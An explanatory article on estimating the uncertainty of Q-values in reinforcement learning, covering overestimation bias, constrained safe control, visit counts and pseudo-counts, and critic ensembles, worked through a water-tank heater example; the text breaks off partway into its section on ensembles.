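# Estimating the uncertainty of Q-values with ensembles and visit counts, and using it for safe control

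## What Q-values are and why their estimates go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state, that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. An action can affect rewards many steps later, so the agent needs a measure of an action's value that includes more than the immediate reward.

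The Q-value is that measure. For a policy π, the Q-value of action a in state s is the expected sum of future rewards if the agent takes a in s and follows π from then on:

Q(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all the randomness in the task. If the agent had the correct Q-values for the best possible policy, it could act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. But it has only estimates learned from what it has tried so far, and these can be badly wrong where it has tried little. Researchers mainly detect such estimates by counting how often the agent has tried an action, or by training several estimators and measuring how much they disagree. Whether either method can detect an error depends on where the error comes from.

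The numerical examples use a toy task small enough to work by hand. An agent controls the heater of a water tank, and the state is the tank's temperature band. In the state "warm", the agent can choose Low, High, Boost or Drain. It earns reward for the heat the tank delivers. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and about 0.35 if ten steps later.

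### How an agent learns Q-values

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, the classic method, in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The agent keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The target is r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α sets how far the entry moves toward the target. Suppose the estimate for High in "warm" is 5.3. The agent takes High, earns a reward of 1 and finds the tank still warm, where the highest estimate is 7.0, for Boost. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 7.0 = 7.3, and with α = 0.1 the estimate for High rises to 5.5. Only the reward of 1 came from the tank, and the other 6.3 came from the estimate for Boost, so if that estimate is wrong, some of its error has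 passed into the estimate for High.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the true values of the best policy. The proof requires bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many tries of every action in every state. No real agent meets the last condition, and most modern agents also lack separate entries because they use a neural network instead of a table.

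Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns what each action is worth without learning how the tank behaves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a model-based method as one that first learns to predict the next state and the reward, then works out a policy from those predictions. A model-free agent stores only one number for Boost, 7.0, which doesn't show whether it has tried the action twice or two thousand times.

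Q-learning is also off-policy. Its target uses the estimated value of the next action that looks best, whether or not the agent took that action, so the agent can learn from data that another policy produced, such as an older version of itself or a human operator. The agent therefore needs much less new data, but the target can depend on estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data.

If the heater accepts any power setting instead of four fixed ones, the agent cannot find the maximum Q-value by checking every action. Actor-critic methods instead use a critic, usually a neural network, to estimate Q-values, and an actor, a second network that holds the policy π, to output an action. The critic's target becomes r + γQ(s′,π(s′)), with the actor's choice in place of the maximum. Training adjusts the actor's parameters to increase Q(s,π(s)). A plain table of Q-values is also called a critic.

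### Putting a limit on cost

Reward alone is an awkward way to express "deliver heat, but don't overheat the tank". Safe reinforcement learning therefore often adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and J_c(π) for the same sum of costs. The task is then:

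maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

In the tank example, overheating has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. The limit d on discounted future cost is 0.2. An action with a 20% chance of overheating the tank immediately, and no risk afterwards, is exactly at the limit.

The agent trains a cost critic to predict cost. It works like the reward critic, with c in place of r. The constraint applies to the policy's average cost, not to each action. But *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) also applies d to individual actions, and treats an action as safe in a given state if its cost Q-value is at most d. The tank example follows that convention.

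The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to put a price on cost. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ( J_c(π) − d )

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of cost. The agent improves its policy using the current λ, then raises λ if expected cost exceeds d and lowers it, never below zero, if expected cost is less than d. In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel showed in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that λ tends to oscillate and overshoot, so agents break the limit during training. They damped the oscillations with terms from control engineering. Researchers were still studying the underlying problem in late 2026. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the exact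 solution for λ is zero until average cost exceeds the limit, even when the cost estimates are exact. The penalty therefore starts only after the violation, and delayed cost estimates can delay it further.

Suppose the tank's agent has reached these estimates in the state "warm", and the price of cost is currently 10:

| Action | Estimated reward Q-value | Estimated cost Q-value | Reward minus 10 × cost |
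|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0 | 0.05 | 3.5 |
| High | 5.5 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| Boost | 7.0 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| Drain | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Boost has the highest score by a wide margin. If its true cost were 0.40, its score would be 3.0, below both Low and High, and its cost would be twice the limit. The multiplier magnifies errors in the cost critic along with the cost itself. Worse, where the multiplier's update relies on the cost critic, an estimate that is too low decreases the multiplier when it should increase.

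### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes, which no amount of data removes. If we don't know whether Boost overheats the tank in 5% or 40% of tries, that uncertainty is epistemic. Even if a thousand tries settled the figure at 5%, we still wouldn't know whether the next Boost would overheat the tank, and that uncertainty is aleatoric.

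A limit on expected cost already accounts for aleatoric uncertainty. Under a limit of 0.2, an action with a well-established 15% risk of immediate overheating and no later risk is acceptable. But the expected cost does not account for the chance that the 15% is wrong. A test of whether an estimate is reliable therefore has to isolate epistemic uncertainty. A signal that rises wherever outcomes are noisy would make the agent reject actions whose risks it knows well.

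### Too few tries, or none

The simplest source of error is a small sample. Suppose Boost immediately overheats the tank in 30% of tries. The probability of four tries without an accident is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So about a quarter of the time, an agent that has tried Boost four times has no direct evidence that Boost can overheat the tank, and its cost estimate includes only whatever cost it expects from later steps. A hundred tries without an accident would be practically impossible.

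Estimates for actions the agent has never tried have a different problem, because they aren't based on any outcome. In a table, each one is still the initial value the programmer chose. That value is often zero, which in a table of costs marks every untried action as perfectly safe. Drain's estimate of 0.00 is one of these initial values.

A neural network outputs a value even for untried actions by generalising from the actions in its data, with no guarantee that the value is accurate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and showed that it arises easily. They trained two agents simultaneously on the same data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one agent chose the robot's actions. The other performed far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. Its policy favoured actions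 that differed somewhat from those in the data, so its targets relied on extrapolated values. In another experiment, an agent trained only on an expert's data soon began to favour actions the expert had not taken, because the network extrapolated high values for them.

If an agent that keeps collecting data overrates an untried action, it will try the action, and the outcome will correct the estimate. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction. Trying actions is also risky in the tank, because the agent finds out that it has overrated an action when the tank overheats.

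It is still hard to tell where a network is extrapolating. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) found that existing ways of estimating the uncertainty of deep Q-values are brittle, and that the estimated uncertainty sometimes collapses in regions where the agent has no data.

### Choosing the best of several noisy estimates

Even estimates that are right on average become biased once an agent picks the best of them. Take two actions with the same true reward Q-value of 5.0 and the same true cost Q-value of 0.25, which is over the limit. Let each reward estimate be off by +1 or −1 and each cost estimate by +0.10 or −0.10, with equal chances and independently. Four cases are then equally likely for each signal:

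| Reward estimates | Highest | Cost estimates | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | 6 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 6, 4 | 6 | 0.35, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4, 6 | 6 | 0.15, 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **Average** | **0.20** |

Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but on average the highest reward estimate is half a point too high and the lowest cost estimate is 0.05 too low. In three cases out of four, the lowest cost estimate is 0.15, comfortably within the limit, when the action's true cost is 0.25. Both biases are dangerous because they make the agent expect too much reward and too little harm.

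The effect does not depend on these particular numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that with m equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by (m−1)/(m+1) on average, or a third for two actions and three fifths for four. It also proves a bound that holds whatever the source of the errors. If the estimates in a state are right on average across equally good actions but have a mean squared error C, the highest exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m−1)). *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite bias for cost estimates, where zero-mean noise makes the expected minimum fall below the true minimum, and measures such underestimation in two standard safe-learning algorithms.

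The bias then compounds because the inflated value enters the next target. Suppose every state offers the same two-way choice with the same noise in the reward estimates. Each target then includes 0.9 times the half-point bias, plus 0.9 times the bias already in the next state's estimates. The total bias B settles where B = 0.9(B + 0.5), so B = 4.5, and a true value of 5.0 would be estimated as 9.5. This is a bad case, since real noise shrinks as data accumulate, but it shows how modest errors at each step can add up to a bias nearly as large as the value the agent is trying to estimate.

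Actor-critic methods can also overestimate Q-values, even though their target contains no maximum. Training moves the actor towards actions the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under mild assumptions that this causes overestimation, and measured it on simulated walking and hopping robots. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a simulation in which zero-mean noise pushed Q-values above their optimal level when the target took a maximum, but had minimal effect when the target averaged over the policy's actions. That comparison leaves out the training of the actor.

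Known remedies reduce overestimation only partly. In 2015 van Hasselt and colleagues found large overestimates in DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that plays Atari video games from the screen image. Their fix, Double DQN, uses one network to choose the next action and an older copy of that network to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) measured Double DQN on 57 Atari games and found that it still overestimated in all but one. The paper's own algorithm trains two Q-functions, each of which evaluates the other's choices. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the games but did not eliminate it. When the two functions had entirely separate networks, they often underestimated instead, and scores were lower than when the networks shared layers.

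If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent still chooses the same action, because the ranking of the actions is unchanged. But a uniform error in cost estimates can make an unsafe action look safe, because the agent compares each estimate with a fixed limit. If every cost estimate is 0.1 too low, an action with a true cost of 0.25 is estimated at 0.15 and wrongly passes any limit between those two values.

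In the state "warm", all four actions have estimated costs below 0.2, and Boost has the highest estimated reward. The agent has taken Low and High many times, Boost only a few times, and Drain never. It needs to know which of these four estimates are reliable enough to act on.

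## Measuring uncertainty by counting visits

The simplest way to spot a Q-value based on too few tries is to check the visit count n(s,a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. An agent with a table of Q-values needs only a second table of the same size to hold the counts.

Suppose the tank's operator has replaced the heating element and reset every count to zero. Since then, in the state "warm", the agent has taken Low and Drain 400 times each, High 9 times and Boost twice. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the estimated Q-values are unchanged.

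### From a count to an error bar

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, turns a count into a margin of error. Let the agent observe n independent outcomes, each between 0 and R, with true mean μ and observed average m. If X is a single outcome, then for any t > 0 the chance that m is too high by at least ε satisfies

P(m − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tnε) × ( E[e^(t(X−μ))] )ⁿ

This is Markov's inequality for the variable e^(tn(m−μ)). Because X stays within a range of length R, the expectation on the right is at most e^(t²R²/8), so the whole bound is at most e^(−tnε + nt²R²/8). The best choice of t is 4ε/R², which gives e^(−2nε²/R²). Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so the chance of an error of either kind is at most twice that. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives the width of the error bar:

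ε = R √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Only n changes as the agent learns, so the error bar's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as many tries. The width depends much less on δ. A controller that checks many actions at many moments needs a far smaller δ than one that checks a single estimate once, but cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.00005 widens the error bar by only about 70%.

In the tank, a try either overheats the water or doesn't, so R = 1. With δ = 0.05 the counts give:

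| Action | Visits n | 1/√n | 95% error bar on the risk of immediate overheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 0.05 | ±0.07 |
| High | 9 | 0.33 | ±0.45 |
| Boost | 2 | 0.71 | ±0.96 |
| Drain | 400 | 0.05 | ±0.07 |

Two tries of Boost reveal very little about its risk. Its estimated cost is 0.10 and the limit is 0.2, so if all the cost came from immediate overheating, the agent would need an error bar below 0.10 to call Boost safe, which takes 185 tries. High has an estimate of 0.16, much closer to the limit, and would need about 1,150 tries. If Boost's true risk were 30%, those 185 tries would overheat the tank about 55 times. A controller can use the count to avoid Boost, but the count doesn't make it any faster or safer to collect the missing data.

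The error bar covers only the outcome of the present step, and including uncertainty about later steps requires a further method to carry it back. The width also ignores how noisy the outcomes are, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance possible within the range R. If High's rewards vary ten times as much as Low's, the typical error after 400 tries is ten times as large, yet 1/√n is the same for both. Bernstein's inequality corrects for this by using the observed variance. Even with the plain count, the width keeps shrinking as tries accumulate, however random the outcomes are. A safety check needs this property so that aleatoric uncertainty isn't counted as ignorance.

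### Q-learning with a count bonus

Most of the theory of visit counts comes from research on exploration, where the agent adds the width to its estimate. This makes the estimate optimistic, so the agent tries actions that might turn out to be good. A cautious controller can instead subtract the width from reward estimates or add it to cost estimates.

An early algorithm of this kind is MBIE-EB, which Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman published in 2008. It is model-based. The agent estimates the average reward r̂(s,a) and the probabilities of the next state from its records, then solves

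V(s) = max over a of [ r̂(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] + β/√n(s,a) ]

where V(s) is the value of the best action in s and β sets the size of the bonus. The square root matters. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus as small as β/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because such an agent explores too little. MBIE-EB also has to solve its equation for every state each time the agent acts, which is practical only for small problems.

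Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, showed that ordinary Q-learning can manage without the model. Their setting differs slightly from the tank's. The task runs in episodes of H steps without discounting, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no Q-value can exceed H. The agent keeps a separate table for each step of the episode. There are S states and A actions, T is the total number of steps, and p is the probability of failure that the designer will accept. The algorithm goes as follows:

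1. Set every Q-value to H, the highest possible value, and every count to 0.
2. Take the action with the highest Q-value and add 1 to its count, which is now n.
3. Compute the bonus b = c √(H³ι/n), where c is a constant and ι = ln(SAT/p).
4. Update the estimate with Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + V(s′) + b ], using the step size α = (H+1)/(H+n).
5. Set V(s) to the highest Q-value in s, or to H if that is lower.

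The step size α is larger than 1/n to reduce the weight of early targets, which came from poor estimates of the next state. A step size of 1/n would make the estimate a plain average of all past targets. A discount of 0.9 corresponds roughly to H = 10, so at the 400th visit α is 11/410, or 2.7%, compared with 0.25% for a plain average. Roughly the most recent tenth of the visits carries most of the weight.

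Forgetting contributes one of the three factors of H in the bonus, because it makes the algorithm rely on fewer visits than it has made. The squares of the weights add up to as much as 2H/n, whereas equal weights would give 1/n. The other two factors come from Hoeffding's argument, which puts H² under the square root because the value of the next state can vary by up to H. Earlier outcomes affect when the agent returns to a state, so the next states are not independent draws. Jin and colleagues therefore use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for such dependence.

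With this bonus, every estimate is at least as high as the true optimal value, at all times and with probability at least 1 − p. The agent can then lose reward only by following an estimate that is too high, and each time it does so the count rises and the bonus falls. Over N visits to one pair, bonuses proportional to 1/√n add up to about 2√N, so the total loss grows with the square root of time. Jin and colleagues prove that the regret, the total shortfall in expected reward compared with the best policy, is at most of the order of

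√(H⁴SAT)

up to logarithmic factors. A Bernstein bonus reduces H⁴ to H³ once T is large enough, and no algorithm can do better than H². According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a survey, a later model-free algorithm called UCB-Advantage reaches that limit up to logarithmic factors.

Without a bonus, the outcome can be much worse. Jin and colleagues describe a task in which the agent receives a reward only if it chooses the one correct action at each of the first H/2 steps. An agent that starts with all Q-values at zero has nothing to guide it until it succeeds by chance. With four actions and H = 20, the probability of that is at most about one in a million per episode.

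These guarantees are of little use for judging how accurate a particular Q-value is at a given time. For example, in a tank with ten temperature bands, four actions and H = 10, with c = 1, p = 0.05 and T = 1,000,000, the bonus is still about 7.2 after 400 visits, on a scale where the maximum is 10. It takes about 20,000 visits to fall to 1. In practice, designers replace the whole factor in front of 1/√n with a number β that they tune for the task. The bonus still shrinks as 1/√n, but the guarantee no longer holds. The resulting width therefore ranks actions by how well the agent knows them, but it isn't a confidence interval.

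### States that never repeat

A count is useful only if states recur. If the tank's state is a temperature to two decimal places, a water level and a flow rate, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Every count is then 0 or 1, even in conditions where the agent has run for months. The agent needs a pseudo-count, which rises when it visits similar states.

Bellemare and colleagues obtained one from a density model, which assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to a state now, and ρ′ the probability it would give after seeing that state once more. If the model were really counting, there would be a pseudo-count N and a total M such that

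ρ = N/M and ρ′ = (N+1)/(M+1)

Solving the two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more visit raises the probability of a tank state from 0.0200 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. For a state with the same initial probability but a pseudo-count of 50, one more visit would barely raise the probability. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives an approximate form, N ≈ 1/(e^g − 1), where g is the increase in the logarithm of the probability.

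Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking up for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen started near zero, rose during the crossings and correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the agent visited more often. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, which were about 140,000 for the start and 1,285 for the top, and their ratio was wrong too. These errors hardly matter for exploration, where the designer tunes β anyway, but they matter a good deal for a safety rule such as "use the fallback controller below 50 visits", because its threshold is a number of actual visits.

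The pseudo-count worked very well as an exploration bonus for its time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where most earlier agents scored close to zero, the 2016 agent learned to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames.

The density model has to meet awkward conditions, though. The probability it assigns to a state must never fall after another visit to that state, and its learning rate must decay over time, according to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017). Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) point out in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the model must also train exactly once on each visit, which rules out training it on batches of stored data, as is usual for neural networks.

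### Counting with a hash table

Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016), in *#Exploration*, took a cruder route: they grouped similar states and counted the groups. Their hash function, SimHash, turns a state into a string of k plus and minus signs:

code(s) = sign( A g(s) )

Here g(s) is a list of D numbers that describes the state, and A is a fixed k × D matrix of random numbers. Each row of A defines a plane through the origin, and the corresponding sign shows which side of the plane g(s) is on. States on the same side of every plane share a code and therefore a count. A larger k gives more signs and so divides the states into finer groups.

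SimHash compares only the directions of state vectors. With raw sensor readings, a tank at 80 degrees with 2 metres of water gets the same code as one at 40 degrees with 1 metre, so their visits are counted together. This happens because doubling both readings doesn't change the sign of any projection. Subtracting each sensor's average from its readings first puts the two states in different directions.

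Tang and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games that require a lot of exploration. They trained each agent for 50 million steps with TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and added a bonus of β/√n for the code of each screen. Plain SimHash on the pixels raised the average score from 2,869 to 4,683 in Frostbite and from 121 to 263 in Venture, but left Montezuma's Revenge at 0. A hand-designed description of where objects were on the screen worked better in the last two games, raising Venture to 616 and Montezuma's Revenge to 238.

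The agents counted screens regardless of the action taken. Tang and colleagues also tried counting state-action pairs in Frostbite and found no consistent advantage, possibly because a sufficiently random policy tries most actions in a new state anyway. But counting states alone is unsuitable for judging Q-values. The agent has visited "warm" 811 times, so a state count would give Boost a width of 0.035 instead of the correct 0.71. To judge an action, the density model, hash function or network must receive the action along with the state.

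### Counting with random targets

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced a method that uses two neural networks instead of a density model or groups of states. The first network has fixed random weights, and its output for each state is an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce that output on the states the agent visits. Its squared error tends to be small for states like the ones it was trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error can be used to measure novelty.

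The method is popular and takes little compute, but its output has no natural unit. How fast the error falls with repeated visits depends on the network's architecture and training. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists two further drawbacks: the random network needs suitable initial weights, and the signal fades over time as the second network learns to generalise. Fading hinders exploration, but it is worse in a safety check, because the second network can learn to imitate the first in places the agent has never been, which makes those places look familiar.

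Lobel and colleagues found a training target that does produce counts. Each time the agent visits a state, the algorithm flips a coin and stores the result, +1 or −1, as the label for that visit. A network then learns to predict the label from the state. Since the labels are random, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of all the labels for that state. For n labels c₁, …, c_n the expected square of that average is

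E[ ((c₁ + … + c_n)/n)² ] = (1/n²) × (n × 1 + 0) = 1/n

because every label squared is 1 and the products of different labels average out to zero. For Boost, with two visits, the average is +1, 0, 0 or −1 with equal chances. Its square is 1, 0, 0 or 1, which averages to 1/2.

A single coin gives a very noisy estimate, so the algorithm flips d coins at each visit and averages the d squares. The experiments used d = 20. With that many coins, the estimate of 1/9 for High, which has nine visits, has a standard deviation of about 0.033. The inferred count would typically fall between 7 and 13, which is accurate enough to tell High from Low but not to enforce an exact threshold.

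Lobel and colleagues note that the network's output tends to be close to zero for states very different from those it has seen, just as it is for states with very high counts. They therefore add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that an untrained state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. Without this correction, a safety check can assign the highest confidence to states where the agent has no experience.

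Lobel and colleagues tested the accuracy of the counts in a simulated grid of 42 × 42 cells. The networks received only images of the grid, while the researchers tracked the true counts. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip network predicted 1/√n accurately. A density-model method gave the same bonus to states with one visit and states with 25. Random network distillation did better than the density model, but its bonus varied widely and fell faster than 1/√n at high counts. The ranking was similar in a taxi game where a random policy reached about 6,500 distinct states. These comparisons cover only states the agent had visited, so they don't test the correction for unseen states, where errors matter most for a safety check.

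*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses the coin-flip network to estimate how often a language model's training has covered a prompt and answer. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the coin flips with draws from a normal distribution centred on the output of a fixed random network. The squared distance between the trained network's output and that centre, divided by the variance, again averages 1/n. As the variance shrinks to zero, the method becomes random network distillation.

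Normal draws are a questionable choice for small counts. Lobel and colleagues had already proved that coin flips give the least noisy estimate of 1/n among all distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. After one visit, the coin-flip estimate is exactly 1, whereas for a normal draw the same formula gives an estimate with a standard deviation of about 1.4, or 0.32 after averaging 20 outputs. The difference nearly vanishes at high counts, but a safety check depends on the low ones. Fang and colleagues also use the squared distance as the bonus, so the bonus shrinks as 1/n and its square root is needed to get an error bar.

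### Counting along directions

Another method counts how much data the agent has in each direction of a feature space. It describes each state-action pair by a list of features φ(s,a) and adds up what the agent has seen in a matrix:

A = λI + Σ φφᵀ

The sum is over all past visits, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that makes A invertible. The width for a new pair is

w = √( φᵀ A⁻¹ φ )

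In linear regression, this is the standard error of the prediction for φ, apart from the noise level and the effect of λ.

An ordinary table is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others (a one-hot encoding). Each visit to pair j adds 1 to the j-th diagonal entry of A and leaves the other entries unchanged. After n_j visits to each pair j, A is diagonal with entries λ + n_j, its inverse is diagonal with entries 1/(λ + n_j), and the width for pair j is 1/√(λ + n_j). With λ = 0 and at least one visit, the width is 1/√n_j.

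With shared features, visits to one action also narrow the width of others. Describe the three heating actions by two features, a constant 1 and the extra power x, with x = 0 for Low, 1 for High and 2 for Boost. Use only the 400 visits to Low and 9 to High, and set λ = 0. Then

A = [ 409 9 ; 9 9 ]

and the widths are 0.05 for Low, 0.33 for High and 0.67 for Boost. The first two match the table of counts. Boost gets a finite width without a single try, as though the agent had tried it about twice, because two points determine a line and the line extends to x = 2. Adding Boost's two real tries reduces its width to 0.49.

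That reduction is justified only if cost rises linearly with power. If the water begins to boil somewhere between High and Boost, the smaller width understates the uncertainty. The features must be able to represent whatever makes the new action dangerous, and designers often learn what that is only after an accident.

The coin-flip network is closely related to this method. If the network is linear, its weights are the least-squares fit to the random labels, and the expected square of its output for φ is φᵀ(Σ φφᵀ)⁻¹φ, the squared width with λ = 0. Lobel and colleagues proved an equivalent result and noted that one-hot features give ordinary counts. A deep coin-flip network can be thought of as doing the same with features it learns itself, though the proof does not cover deep networks.

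In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) treat covariance widths, approximate counts and random network distillation as interchangeable measures of uncertainty in one algorithm. They distinguish between adding the uncertainty estimate to the Q-value only when the agent chooses an action and adding it to the reward during training. The first is much easier to use for a safety check, because the Q-values remain estimates of real reward or cost. The second mixes uncertainty into the Q-values, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

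### Which visits to count

All these methods require a decision about which experiences are alike. A designer must also decide what to do with old visits when the plant, the control engineer's term for the equipment under control, changes. Mistakes show up when the designer compares the counts with the prediction errors, the gaps between the targets and the current estimates:

| Mistake | Symptom |
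|---|---|
| The groups of states are too coarse | At high counts, errors vary systematically with something the state leaves out, such as the water level |
| The groups are too fine | Counts stay near 1 and widths stay large, however long the agent runs |
| The state includes an irrelevant or random variable | Counts start again whenever that variable changes |
| The agent keeps old visits after the plant changes | Errors jump in one direction while widths stay small |
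| The agent discards old visits too soon | Widths grow for routine actions whose predictions are still accurate |

Tang and colleagues tested different group sizes by changing the number of signs in the hash code. In Frostbite, average scores were 3,326 with 16 signs, 4,683 with 256 and 1,117 with 512. Sixteen signs allow only 65,536 codes, so different kinds of screen shared a code. With 512, trivial details of the image made almost every screen look new. In Venture, the score was 0 with 16 signs and highest, at 306, with 512, so no single setting suits every task. Groups that are too coarse or too fine both lower scores in exploration, but coarse groups are more dangerous in safe control because they give a hazardous state the good record of its neighbours. Overly fine groups send the controller to its fallback too often, which is annoying but easy to notice.

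The same researchers encountered the irrelevant-variable problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent scored 5,661 with a hand-designed code that left out enemy positions, but only 1,672 when the code included them. Each new enemy position produced a new code, so the agent kept collecting bonuses for watching enemies move. Exploration researchers call the extreme case the noisy TV problem, and *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mistaking noise for novelty. Counting avoids that mistake when only the outcomes are random, but not when the randomness is part of the state. A faulty sensor that flickers at random would have the same effect in the tank.

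A change in the plant is harder to handle because the old counts are still correct but no longer relevant. Suppose scale builds up on the new heating element after the agent's first 400 uses of Low. The count remains 400 and the width 0.05, although those 400 uses were of a cleaner heater. The step size of Jin and colleagues helps the estimate recover. With H = 10, after 40 more uses the old visits carry about 35% of the weight in the Q-value, compared with 91% in a plain average. But the count has risen to 440, so the width has shrunk slightly when it should have grown.

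Resetting the counts after a repair, the operator's remedy at the start of this example, works when someone knows that the plant has changed. For slow wear, the agent can instead multiply a pair's count by a factor such as 0.99 before adding each new visit. The count then levels off at 100, so the width never falls below 0.1. Training on a short record of recent states has a similar effect, but it can discard too much. Lobel and colleagues found that when they trained the coin-flip network this way, states with high counts dropped out of the record and were treated as new when they reappeared. They used a longer record to reduce the problem. That helps in a game whose rules never change, but it would preserve outdated visits in a plant that wears.

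Even a perfect count describes only the data. A neural critic can have 400 examples of an action and still estimate its value badly, because it trained too little or because later training on other states disturbed what it had learned. In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) call visit counts infeasible to compute or even approximate in high-dimensional or continuous settings. The coin-flip network's accuracy on images of a grid seems to contradict this, although the grid had fewer than 2,000 cells and nobody has comparable true counts for a complex plant. Their algorithm uses the spread among several estimates of the same Q-value instead of a count bonus. Their proof covers only the tabular case, but a neural critic's errors can show up in that spread even where the count is high.

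## Training several critics so that their disagreement is informative

If two critics learn the same task from the same experience and give different Q-values for the same action in the same state, at least one of them is wrong. The agent can measure that difference without knowing the correct value or having a rule for which states are alike. But critics can also agree and all be wrong, so the designer has to train them so that they agree only where the data tightly constrain their estimates.

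### Building the ensemble

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Create K critics and give each one its own random starting weights.
2. Give each critic a different sample of the data.
3. Add a fixed random function to each critic, which training never changes.
4. When the agent has to act, compute the mean and the standard deviation of the K Q-values for each action.

With Q₁, …, Q_K for the critics' estimates of one action, the mean m and the disagreement u are

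m = (1/K) Σ Q_k and u = √( (1/K) Σ (Q_k − m)² )

Many published ensembles skip step 2 or step 3. Each of the first three steps creates differences between the critics that data later remove, but each works differently and misses different errors.

Starting weights are the simplest source of differences between critics. In an ensemble of tables, each critic begins with a random entry for Boost. With a step size of 0.1, every try replaces a tenth of that entry, so 81% of the initial differences remain after two tries, 39% after nine and practically none after 400. A neural network replays its stored tries thousands of times, so the differences fade much faster for the actions in its data. For other actions, the starting weights still influence the output. Bai, Wang and colleagues illustrated this in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by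 training ten networks with the same architecture but different starting weights on the same 60 data points. The deviation between their outputs rose smoothly with distance from the points, although in harder tasks it can collapse far from the data.

Bootstrapping, a resampling method from statistics, gives each critic its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the real one, so some tries appear more than once and others not at all. Suppose one of High's nine tries overheated the tank. About 35% of the critics will then draw no accident, 39% will draw one, and the rest will draw two or more. The accident rates in their datasets will have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 400 tries and the same accident rate, it would be 0.016, because the spread shrinks as 1/√n, as does the width computed from a visit count.

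However, resampling can't produce an outcome that never happened. If Boost's true accident risk is 30%, there is a 49% chance that both of its tries pass without an accident. Every resample of those two tries is then also free of accidents, so all the critics learn that Boost is safe.

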